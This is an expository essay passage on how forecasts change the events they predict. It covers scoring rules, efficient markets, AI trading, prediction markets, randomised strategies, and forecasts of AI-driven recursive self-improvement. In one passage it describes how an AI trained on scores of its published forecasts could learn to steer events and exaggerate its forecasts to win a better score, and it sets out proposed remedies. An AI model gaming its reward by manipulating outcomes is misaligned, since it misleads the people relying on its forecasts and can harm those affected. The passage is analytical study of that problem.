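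For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the election example, ε is 0.3. A pollster who starts at 52% and then publishes each result as her next forecast will publish 52.6%, 52.78% and 52.83%, removing 70% of the remaining error each time. If voters reacted strongly against the leader, so that the 0.3 became −1.5, her forecasts would be 52%, 49%, 53.5%, 46.75% and 56.9%. Her errors would keep growing, even though a forecast of 50.8% would come true. Greater trust in a forecaster can raise ε past this limit.

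The theory assumes that the same model always provokes the same reaction, which is a kind of stationarity. But people may learn to distrust a forecaster or exploit her forecasts. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that organisations should keep overseeing such systems instead of looking for an equilibrium, which seems sensible where reactions keep changing.

Forecasters also have to learn from the people they have influenced. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose developers study its existing users to predict how new ones will behave. In the worst case, the existing users follow the forecasts and make them look accurate, while the wider public does the opposite. The paper proves a trade-off between changing the world with forecasts and learning from it, but also finds that retraining on the distorted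 data can improve the guarantees on a model's accuracy.

### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

A forecaster who assigns probability f to an event with true probability p has an expected Brier score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). She controls only the first term unless her forecast can affect p. If it can, she can also improve her score by pushing p towards 0 or 1, where the event is easier to predict.

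An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this works, with the coin toss in their version replaced by an exam. Pupils with good records do better when their teachers expect more of them:

chance of passing = 0.70 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

| Published forecast | Actual chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

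The forecast of 75% is stable and comes true. But a forecaster whose only reward is a low Brier score will announce 83%, knowing that only 77% of these pupils will pass. The exaggeration makes her forecast slightly less accurate, but it lowers her score overall by making the results less uncertain. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives much the same explanation, and suggests that people may be overconfident for a similar reason, if confidence helps them succeed.

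The difference is small here because the pupils react only a little. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes situations in which retraining can lead to the worst possible forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.5 + 0.8 × (forecast − 0.5). Retraining settles at 50%, which is honest and stable but scores 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the chance to 90%, and announcing 0% lowers it to 10%. Either announcement scores 0.10. In an extreme example of Perdomo's, the event's probability is always within one percentage point of the forecast. The calibrated forecast near 50% scores about 0.25, while announcing either 0% or 100% scores 0.01.

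A forecaster whose forecast can change the outcome gets the same score whether she makes the event nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the event is a bank failure, her choice matters a great deal to everyone else. Observers might not be able to tell from her record what she was doing, since they would see confident forecasts that nearly always came true.

An AI system could learn to behave like this without wanting power if its developers published its forecasts and then trained it on the resulting scores. Training on old questions doesn't create the same incentive, because the system's answers can't change events that have already happened.

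In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose changing how developers train such systems. Training normally adjusts a model in whatever direction improves its score. Under their proposal, developers calculate that direction as if the probability of the event were fixed, so training doesn't reward the system for influencing it. The slope of the expected Brier score is then 2(f − p), which is zero only when the forecast f equals the probability p. In the exam example, the system would settle at 75% instead of 83%. The change removes the reward for exaggeration, but it doesn't determine which forecast the system will make about the shaky bank, where two different announcements would come true.

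Developers could instead withhold some forecasts at random and reward the system only for those. The system could not increase its reward by using its forecasts to influence events, because nobody would read the forecasts it was rewarded for. But it would learn to predict what happens when nobody sees the forecast. In the election example, it would forecast 52%, which would be wrong once somebody published it.

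Another possibility is to pursue aims besides accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting an accurate forecast from wanting to influence events, and points out that doctors predict a disease to prevent it. Perdomo likewise suggests building wider goals into the loss function. For example, a system could get a better score when fewer people fall ill. The system would then steer events openly, and people would have to decide beforehand which outcomes they wanted.

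## Competition between forecasters in markets and contests

When traders act on a forecast, they use up the opportunity to profit from it. If an analyst works out that a share will be worth more next week, her buying raises the price today, and next week's rise shrinks or never comes. This is the clearest case in which superior analysis makes something harder for other people to predict, namely the change in price. But the price itself becomes a better forecast of the event that traders are betting on, and anyone can look it up.

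### Samuelson's argument

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard argument in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. It concerns futures contracts, which fix a price today for something that the seller will deliver later, but it works equally well for contracts on a prediction market. Leaving out interest and any reward for bearing risk, it goes like this:

1. Traders buy a contract when its price is below their best forecast of what it will pay, and sell when the price is above it. They stop when today's price equals the best forecast from today's information.
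2. Tomorrow's price will equal the best forecast from tomorrow's information, for the same reason.
3. Today's best forecast is already the average of the forecasts that traders might make tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. If traders expected tomorrow's news to raise their forecast on average, they should raise it today.
4. The expected change in the price between today and tomorrow is therefore zero.

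Suppose a contract pays $1 if parliament passes a bill on Wednesday. A committee will report on Tuesday, and traders think it equally likely to support or oppose the bill. The bill has an 80% chance of passing if the committee supports it and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Monday's price is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 cents. On Tuesday the price will rise or fall by 20 cents, and no trader knows which.

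Now suppose an AI system studies the committee members' past votes and predicts their report with 90% accuracy. When it predicts support, the contract is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 cents, so the system's owner buys until the price reaches 76. When it predicts opposition, she sells until the price falls to 44.

| | Without the AI system | After its owner has traded |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's price | 60 cents | 76 or 44 cents |
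| Typical size of Tuesday's change (standard deviation) | 20 cents | 12 cents |
| Average change on Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score of Monday's price as a forecast of the vote | 0.240 | 0.214 |

Before she trades, the system's owner expects to gain 16 cents on a contract. After she trades, the price is 76 cents and nobody can expect a gain, even with a copy of the system. The price will probably rise to 80 cents, but there is a one in ten chance that it will drop to 40, so on average it stays at 76. Someone who has never heard of the system can get a better forecast of the vote from Monday's price than they could have had before.

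Samuelson's result leaves some features of prices predictable, because it shows only that successive price changes are uncorrelated, not that they are independent. In the example, any trader can predict that the price will move on Tuesday, because she knows when the report is due.

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next month. Nobody can buy the index itself, so trading can't remove its patterns, and its movements are partly predictable. But traders can buy VIX futures, and Aragon, Mehra and Wahal, in *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?*, found that futures prices already account for the predictable movements in the index and are themselves unpredictable.

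### Why some predictability has to survive

In his first step, Samuelson assumes that somebody does the analysis. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that when analysis costs money, a market can't settle at a price that reflects all of it or none of it. If the price already reflected everything an analyst could find out, she would do no better than someone who just looked at the price, so she would stop paying for analysis. But if everyone stopped, the price would reflect no analysis, and the first person to start again would make a good profit.

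In their model the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Those who pay buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so the others can partly infer θ from the price. They can't infer it exactly, because random changes in supply also move the price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks, until paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point

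share of θ revealed by the price = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The share is the squared correlation between the price and θ, a is the traders' risk aversion, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n = 1, the information explains half the variation in returns. In that case, the price reveals 89% of the information when ac is 0.05, and 98% if the cost of analysis, c, falls to a fifth of its original level.

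Cheaper analysis therefore leaves less to exploit, but some remains as long as analysis costs something. More random trading hides the analysts' information better, which attracts more analysts, and the two effects cancel, so the amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula. The formula holds only while some traders pay for analysis and others don't, and it depends on convenient assumptions about risk and bell-shaped distributions. Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove the general case. They also expected little trading in markets where information is very cheap, because everyone would believe nearly the same thing.

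### Share returns after a pattern becomes known

Academic journals have published many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest. They compared these returns in the years the original researchers had studied, in the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

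The average return was 0.58% a month in the original years, 26% lower between those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop is a rough estimate of how much of the pattern was overfitting, because nobody could have traded on a journal article that had not appeared. The estimate may be too high, since some traders probably read drafts. McLean and Pontiff estimate that publication caused the further drop of 32 percentage points. Trading volume in the relevant shares and short selling of those expected to do badly both rose after publication, which is consistent with investors having read the research.

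About two-fifths of the original return survived. Returns fell least where trading against the pattern was costly or risky, for example in shares that few people trade. We would expect some of the return to survive if traders correct a mistake only as far as it is profitable.

Language models can find patterns that no journal has published. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, last revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 whether news headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for each company's share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. For overnight news, GPT-4 got the direction of the first price reaction, measured across all the day's affected shares, right on 93% of days. Nobody could profit from that reaction, because the price had already moved. But prices kept drifting the same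 way for another day or two, especially for small companies and bad news. Buying shares with good headlines and betting against those with bad ones earned 0.34% a day before trading costs.

This advantage shrank. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the variability of returns, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that traders adopted language models and made prices more efficient. The dates fit that explanation badly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the biggest fall came before most investors had anything like it. A Sharpe ratio also has a typical chance error of about 1 when measured over a year and about 2 over a quarter, so either of the later falls could be luck. McLean and Pontiff's evidence is much stronger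 because it covers 97 predictors and an average of thirteen years of returns after publication.

### What AI trading does to prices

Unexpected ChatGPT outages give researchers a natural experiment. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume fell markedly during outages, most of all in companies with recent news. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

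Other evidence complicates this. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, sent the same headlines to models from six providers. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day's share price and two rated it bad. Where the models' ratings varied more, large companies' share prices reacted more slowly on the day the companies announced earnings. Headlines that the models rate differently may simply be ambiguous to people too, which would slow prices even if AI played no part. However, the link between the models' disagreement and later returns weakened by two-thirds during ChatGPT outages, which is some evidence against that explanation.

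Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, examines what it means for a price to become more informative. One investor might visit a supplier and discover unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in public reports. Both investors' trades move the share price, but only the first investor's trades add a fact that wasn't already public. In Shimao's model, an investor's trading responds to a private clue with strength β/(γv), where β is the weight she puts on the clue, γ is her risk aversion, and v is the variance that remains in her forecast.

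In a made-up example, γ is 1, the clue's error has a variance of 1, and chance adds a variance of 1 to the payoff whatever anyone knows. If her analysis of public data leaves a variance of 4, she gives the clue a weight of 0.8 and still faces a variance of 1.8, so her response to the clue is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. If a better AI system cuts the 4 to 1, the weight falls to 0.5 and the variance she faces to 1.5, so her response falls to 0.33. Her forecasts improve, but her trades reveal less of what she learned at the supplier.

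Shimao then trained neural networks to trade in simulated markets. As more of the traders got the stronger network, seeing the price became 12.4% more useful to an observer with little computing power and 6.8% less useful to one with a lot. The benefit of upgrading to the stronger network fell by 44%, because the price already reflected much of what that network could find. These figures average only three training runs. Real data showed a similar pattern. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings forecasts for American companies, adding the current price and two related figures cut squared error by 0.60% for a simple model and 0.14% for a richer one.

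If this holds outside simulations, AI trading makes prices more useful to people who can't do the analysis themselves. But prices could become worse at revealing unpublished facts, such as a factory's unexpected orders, which analysis of public records can't replace.

### Profits on prediction markets

A prediction market's price is easier to interpret than a share price because it refers to one event. The best AI forecasters are about as accurate as good market prices, so their profits should come mainly from markets that few people watch. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this by calculating how much a trader would have made by following various election models. None of the models would have made money against the prediction market Kalshi in the presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million. One model clearly would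 have made money in individual House districts, but the contracts there were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of Kalshi's election trading, too little for the profits to cover the cost of much analysis.

Prices differed even between the busy markets. A trader who took the prices on Polymarket, a rival exchange, as correct and bet accordingly at Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential result. However, that is a single outcome, and the same strategy lost money on the races for governor.

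In 2026 several AI forecasting firms reported profits. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch's $100,000 Kalshi portfolio had grown by 6% since June. Astral Codex Ten reports one founder's claim that his firm was beating the stock market by 25%, but notes that this could be luck.

These figures come largely from people selling forecasts, and we hear about them because they are impressive. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes about sixteen doublings. If a million people each started with $35 and bet everything they had on each of sixteen fair coin tosses, about fifteen of them would win every time and end up with over $2 million. The Preseen developer's system probably used a much better method than this, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. A published list of all its bets would be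 far stronger evidence of skill than the final sum.

AI systems did worse in an experiment that announced its rules and reported all its results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money, and the models that searched the web more did no better. On Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole range of markets, they lost only 1.1% on average, over a shorter period. The models had simple tools, older versions of the software and just 57 days, so the result is weak evidence about specialised systems. It does show that a model can forecast decently and still lose money, because a trader profits only where the price is wrong by more than the cost of trading.

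The Preseen developer did not expect to repeat his success. He told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that people with similar systems had started to compete with it. This is an example of Samuelson's mechanism, in which competition between traders removes predictable profits.

### Unequal access

According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets so much that ordinary people without expensive tools will no longer profit there. He has a commercial interest in this prediction, but his reasoning is sound. Mantic also gives its system paywalled data, so a free chatbot would not fully replace it.

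In the bill example, an ordinary trader thinks the contract is worth 60 cents, so she offers to buy at 58 or sell at 62. The AI's owner sells to her only when the contract is worth 44, and buys from her only when it is worth 76. Either way she loses 14 cents, even though her estimate was perfectly calibrated. She would do better to stop trading and use the market price as her forecast.

Trading may already be concentrated among a small share of traders. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 3.1 million Polymarket accounts and found that the top 1% provided 79.2% of the money at stake. That figure measures participation rather than profit, and large traders aren't necessarily better informed. A market can forecast well with a few well-informed traders, but a mistake they share can more easily distort its price.

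Cheap AI could also narrow the gap between small investors and professionals. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* describes evidence that AI helps small investors process information, and separately reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned higher returns. Both findings can be true if the tools help all investors but help professionals more.

A more serious inequality arises when forecasts are never reflected in market prices. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation of its industry. If the company uses them to decide where to build a factory, nobody else learns what was in them. People outside the company may then find its decisions harder to predict.

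### Opponents who choose at random

Traders make prices unpredictable as a side effect of seeking profit, but people in a direct conflict may want to be unpredictable. The simplest model is matching pennies, a game in which Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the sides match and loses a dollar to him if they differ.

Suppose Ann shows heads 60% of the time. If Bob always shows tails, he wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, for an average gain of 20 cents a round. He can exploit any other habit of Ann's too, if he can find it. To leave him nothing to exploit, Ann must show heads half the time, with no pattern, and the same is true for Bob. People are bad at doing this without a coin because they switch sides too often, so a superhuman analyst would probably beat them. But if Ann follows Scriven's advice and tosses her coin, even a superintelligent Bob will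 only break even on average, as long as he can't see or predict the toss.

Better analysis can make an opponent's actions less predictable. If an enemy had learned a commander's habits, the commander could ask an AI system to find those habits and replace them with random choices. The enemy's predictions would then become less accurate, and a better computer would not restore the lost accuracy.

Random choices can have predictable frequencies. Suppose a thief can rob one of two warehouses, holding goods worth $3 million and $1 million, and a guard can protect only one. The thief gets nothing if he picks the guarded one. If the guard is at the richer warehouse with probability q, the thief can expect 3(1 − q) million dollars from trying that warehouse and q million from trying the other. The guard does best to make these equal, which gives q = 75%. By similar reasoning, the thief should try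 the richer warehouse only 25% of the time. No forecaster can tell which warehouse he will try tonight, but one who understands the game can give a calibrated probability of 25% for the richer one and predict an average loss of $750,000 a night.

Military attackers gain by keeping the time and place of an attack unpredictable. In 1944 German commanders knew that an Allied invasion of France was coming, but many expected it near Calais rather than in Normandy. Preparations on that scale are hard to hide, so a forecaster may be able to predict that a war is near without knowing where it will start. Tax inspectors and police patrols also benefit from being unpredictable, and fraudsters change their methods when a detection system can recognize the old ones.

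Bargaining involves both conflicting and shared interests. A union that threatened a strike only when it meant to call one would reveal its intentions to the employer, so it sometimes bluffs. But both sides usually lose if talks fail, so it can be easier to predict that they will eventually agree than to predict when or on what terms.

In most social events, nobody gains by surprising the forecaster. Farmers don't choose the size of their harvest to mislead grain analysts, and parents don't time births to mislead statisticians. People often want others to predict their actions correctly. Railways publish timetables, and central banks usually hint at interest-rate decisions in advance because surprises can be harmful. In an election, campaign managers may hide where they will spend money next week, but few voters choose a candidate to prove a pollster wrong.

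## Forecasting technology when AI does the research

Scientific discoveries often surprise forecasters because nobody knows beforehand what research will find. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this alone made the course of history unpredictable. If he was right, AI systems that do research could make the future harder to predict just by discovering more.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, the belief that history follows a course that a science of society could predict. His argument has three main steps:

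1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's claim to have shown this "for strictly logical reasons". His argument depends mostly on its second step, and the reason for that step is that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. If a chemist could write down today the formula of the malaria drug that her laboratory will find in 2035, along with the evidence that it works, she would have discovered the drug today.

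Popper's argument resembles the Deep Blue argument and leaves the same gap. It does not rule out forecasts of the rate, cost or effects of discoveries, even by someone who can't predict their content. The chemist's rival might forecast that somebody will find a new malaria drug by 2035, what a dose will cost and how many lives it will save, without knowing the formula.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper*, Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. A superhuman research system could tell people what they would otherwise have discovered in twenty years, but only by discovering it first. It still could not predict its own discoveries of the next year. People with access to the system could learn each result immediately if the owner shared it, while everyone else would find out later.

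Popper also objected to extrapolating trends. A scientific law holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and he thought society was neither. He was right that a trend can always break. Researchers have tested how often trends in technology do break.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of how the cost of aeroplanes fell as factories built more of them. The pattern, now called Wright's law, holds roughly for many products:

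cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 batteries of a new type, the latest one cost $100, and b is 0.32. Each doubling then cuts the cost by about 20%:

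| Batteries ever made | Cost of one battery |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 |
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 4,000 | $64 |
| 8,000 | $51 |
| 16,000 | $41 |

To put dates on these costs, a forecaster also has to predict output. If cumulative output doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year. A forecaster could make the same forecast without Wright's law by extrapolating the past fall in cost. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

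*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with a simple time trend on data for 51 products and technologies. The two methods did about equally well, even though the researchers gave Wright's law the true future output, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Output of most products had grown so steadily that predicting from cumulative output or from time gave nearly the same forecast.

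The methods give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. If a subsidy makes cumulative battery output double every year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall 20% a year, while the time trend still predicts 11%. Wright's law is the better guide here only if making more batteries lowers their cost. Causation may partly run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

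If technological progress depends on the amount of research done rather than on time, AI systems that do ten years of research in one year could make the trends forecasters have plotted over time unreliable.

### How errors grow with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how reliably time trends predict the cost of technologies. They took the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and many industrial chemicals. For each year in a record, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead by extrapolating the average change over the previous five years, without using any later data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

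In the simplest version of their theory, the error grows like this:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The errors are in the logarithm of the cost. K is the typical size of one year's surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The term τ comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the trend from a short record, since a small error in the slope throws the forecast off by more each year. The table gives the typical error for a technology as erratic as solar panels, with K = 0.15. An error of 1.7 means the real cost is typically about 1.7 times higher or lower than the forecast.

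| Years ahead | Typical error, from 5 past changes | Typical error, from 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 times | 1.16 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 2.3 times |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the theory fitted the errors well across all twenty years. On the pinball table, by contrast, the error grew fivefold with every bounce. Technology costs are therefore much easier to forecast than chaotic systems, but a forecast range for twenty years ahead still has to be wide.

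In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their method didn't require knowing how engineers would improve the panels.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. They report that their basic results do not depend on which technologies they include. But more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though there was much less data for those horizons.

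Expert opinion isn't necessarily more reliable. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three.

Farmer and Lafond also found that longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to the sixteen years they could test properly. We would expect this if each technology improved at a fairly constant underlying rate. Popper was right that trends can break, but the breaks in these records were too small or too rare to make extrapolation useless. However, people did nearly all the research behind these records.

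### The record of forecasts about AI

Forecasters have lately underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which experts predicted the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems.

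That looks like five years of expected progress in a few months, but the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the article, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey went out, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. A model with a long-run success rate of 14% on such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten equally good models tried, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 40%. The result suggests that the median expert was too pessimistic, but it is weak evidence of how far off the forecast was.

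In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviewed forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, so knowing the field doesn't seem to give forecasters much of an advantage.

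Forecasts have also overestimated AI progress, as Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine did. His forecast concerned a distant and poorly defined achievement, while the recent panels forecast test scores that developers were actively trying to raise. Forecasters can be too cautious about next year's test scores and still be overconfident about how AI will have changed the world in thirty years.

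### Base rates and trends

A trend forecast starts from a technology's own history, while a base-rate forecast starts from what happened to comparable technologies. Farmer and Lafond combined the two by taking the slope from the technology's own record and using the records of other technologies to judge how wrong such a slope usually is. This works well for costs, which people can measure every year.

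A single discovery has no trend to extrapolate, so the forecaster has to rely on a base rate. Suppose mathematicians have a list of fifty famous unsolved problems and have solved five of them in the past fifty years. That is roughly 0.2% per problem per year, so a given problem has about a 1% chance of being solved in the next five years. But this rate comes from human mathematicians. Once AI systems attempt all fifty problems every week, it could be far too low, and the forecaster can't tell from the list by how much.

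Both methods assume stationarity, which AI that does AI research could break for AI itself, and then for other fields.

### When a technology speeds up its own progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work has changed at the company, which develops Claude. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, when they began to copy short pieces from chatbots. Since 2025, AI agents have written and edited whole files on their own. Improvements in AI can now help speed up the development of later models.

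A simple equation shows what this feedback can do. Let A be the level of a technology, and suppose that the amount A rises in a year is

yearly rise in A = c × A^E

Here c depends on how much research people do, which we hold fixed, and E is the strength of the feedback. If A goes up by 1%, the yearly rise goes up by about E%. When E is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. In general, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes twelve months:

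| Feedback strength E | First three doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 months | 22 months | 13.9 years |
| 1.0 | 36 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 34 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |

If E is 1.1, the doublings come so quickly that A becomes infinite in the equation after about fifteen years. In reality something would stop the growth first, but the equation can't be used to predict what or when. If E is 0.9, A doubles only ten or eleven times in those fifteen years, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

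A forecaster who watched the first three doublings would see a difference of only two or three months between neighbouring rows, which ordinary noise could easily hide. Her trend line would fit the past well in all three cases but go badly wrong later in two of them. More intelligence would not help her much if the early data were all she had. She would need to measure the feedback directly.

### Measuring the feedback in AI research

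Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to do that. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The feedback has two parts:

E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research)

The direct effect is how much earlier ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Its value is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up in calendar time while each step takes more work, for example because more people work in parallel and share their results.

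The second part is new. Suppose the direct effect is 0.6, a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI ability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in ability speeds up research by 0.6%. Then E = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in the laboratory, so that a 1% gain in ability speeds up research by 1%, E becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates without more people or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by measuring ability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so a sustained increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Gaining one point on the index requires roughly 15% more efficiency. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8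 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. In 2026, the company's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a gain of 9% per point compounds to about that much over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But 9% is an average over the period, and the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones.

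The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough to sustain acceleration. If efficiency triples but effort grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%. Effort may well be growing faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

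Two of the economists made much the same point in a note for their employer, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. They call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model (METR, 2026). They list several ways an acceleration could fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

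### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI systems are good at improving only the first. If they make that stage ten times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. If they make it a thousand times more efficient, the total is still just over 50. Progress is fast at first, but further gains then depend on the stage that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely.

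In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think such agents have so far found only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, a forecaster who extrapolates from the first rapid gains will overestimate later progress. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could also make such a forecast too high.

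An acceleration could be narrow as well as short. AI systems learn fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Improving algorithms is often such a task, so AI research might speed up for years while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Anyone predicting unemployment or elections needs to know how quickly progress in the laboratory spreads, which also depends on customers, regulators and local opposition. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

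### How far apart the forecasts are

In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more computing, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

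These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than they appear to. An AI system might be able to build its successor but not triple the rate of progress, if it lacked enough computing power for experiments. Clark also made his forecast nine months later, and his company sells the technology.

Even the lower figures make forecasts much less certain. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every year, but would double three times a year if the acceleration began today. After three years it would have grown 8-fold without the acceleration or 512-fold with it. Whether a forecaster gives the acceleration an 8% or a 20% chance, her median forecast is 8-fold growth, but a range meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time has to include 512-fold.

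This is the clearest way in which superhuman AI could make events harder to predict. The equation has only three quantities, all of which people can understand. The difficulty comes from a small change in one of them, which forecasters can't yet measure accurately and which past records do not contain. A system that measured the feedback better could narrow the range for anyone who saw its estimate.

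### Can AI systems forecast science?

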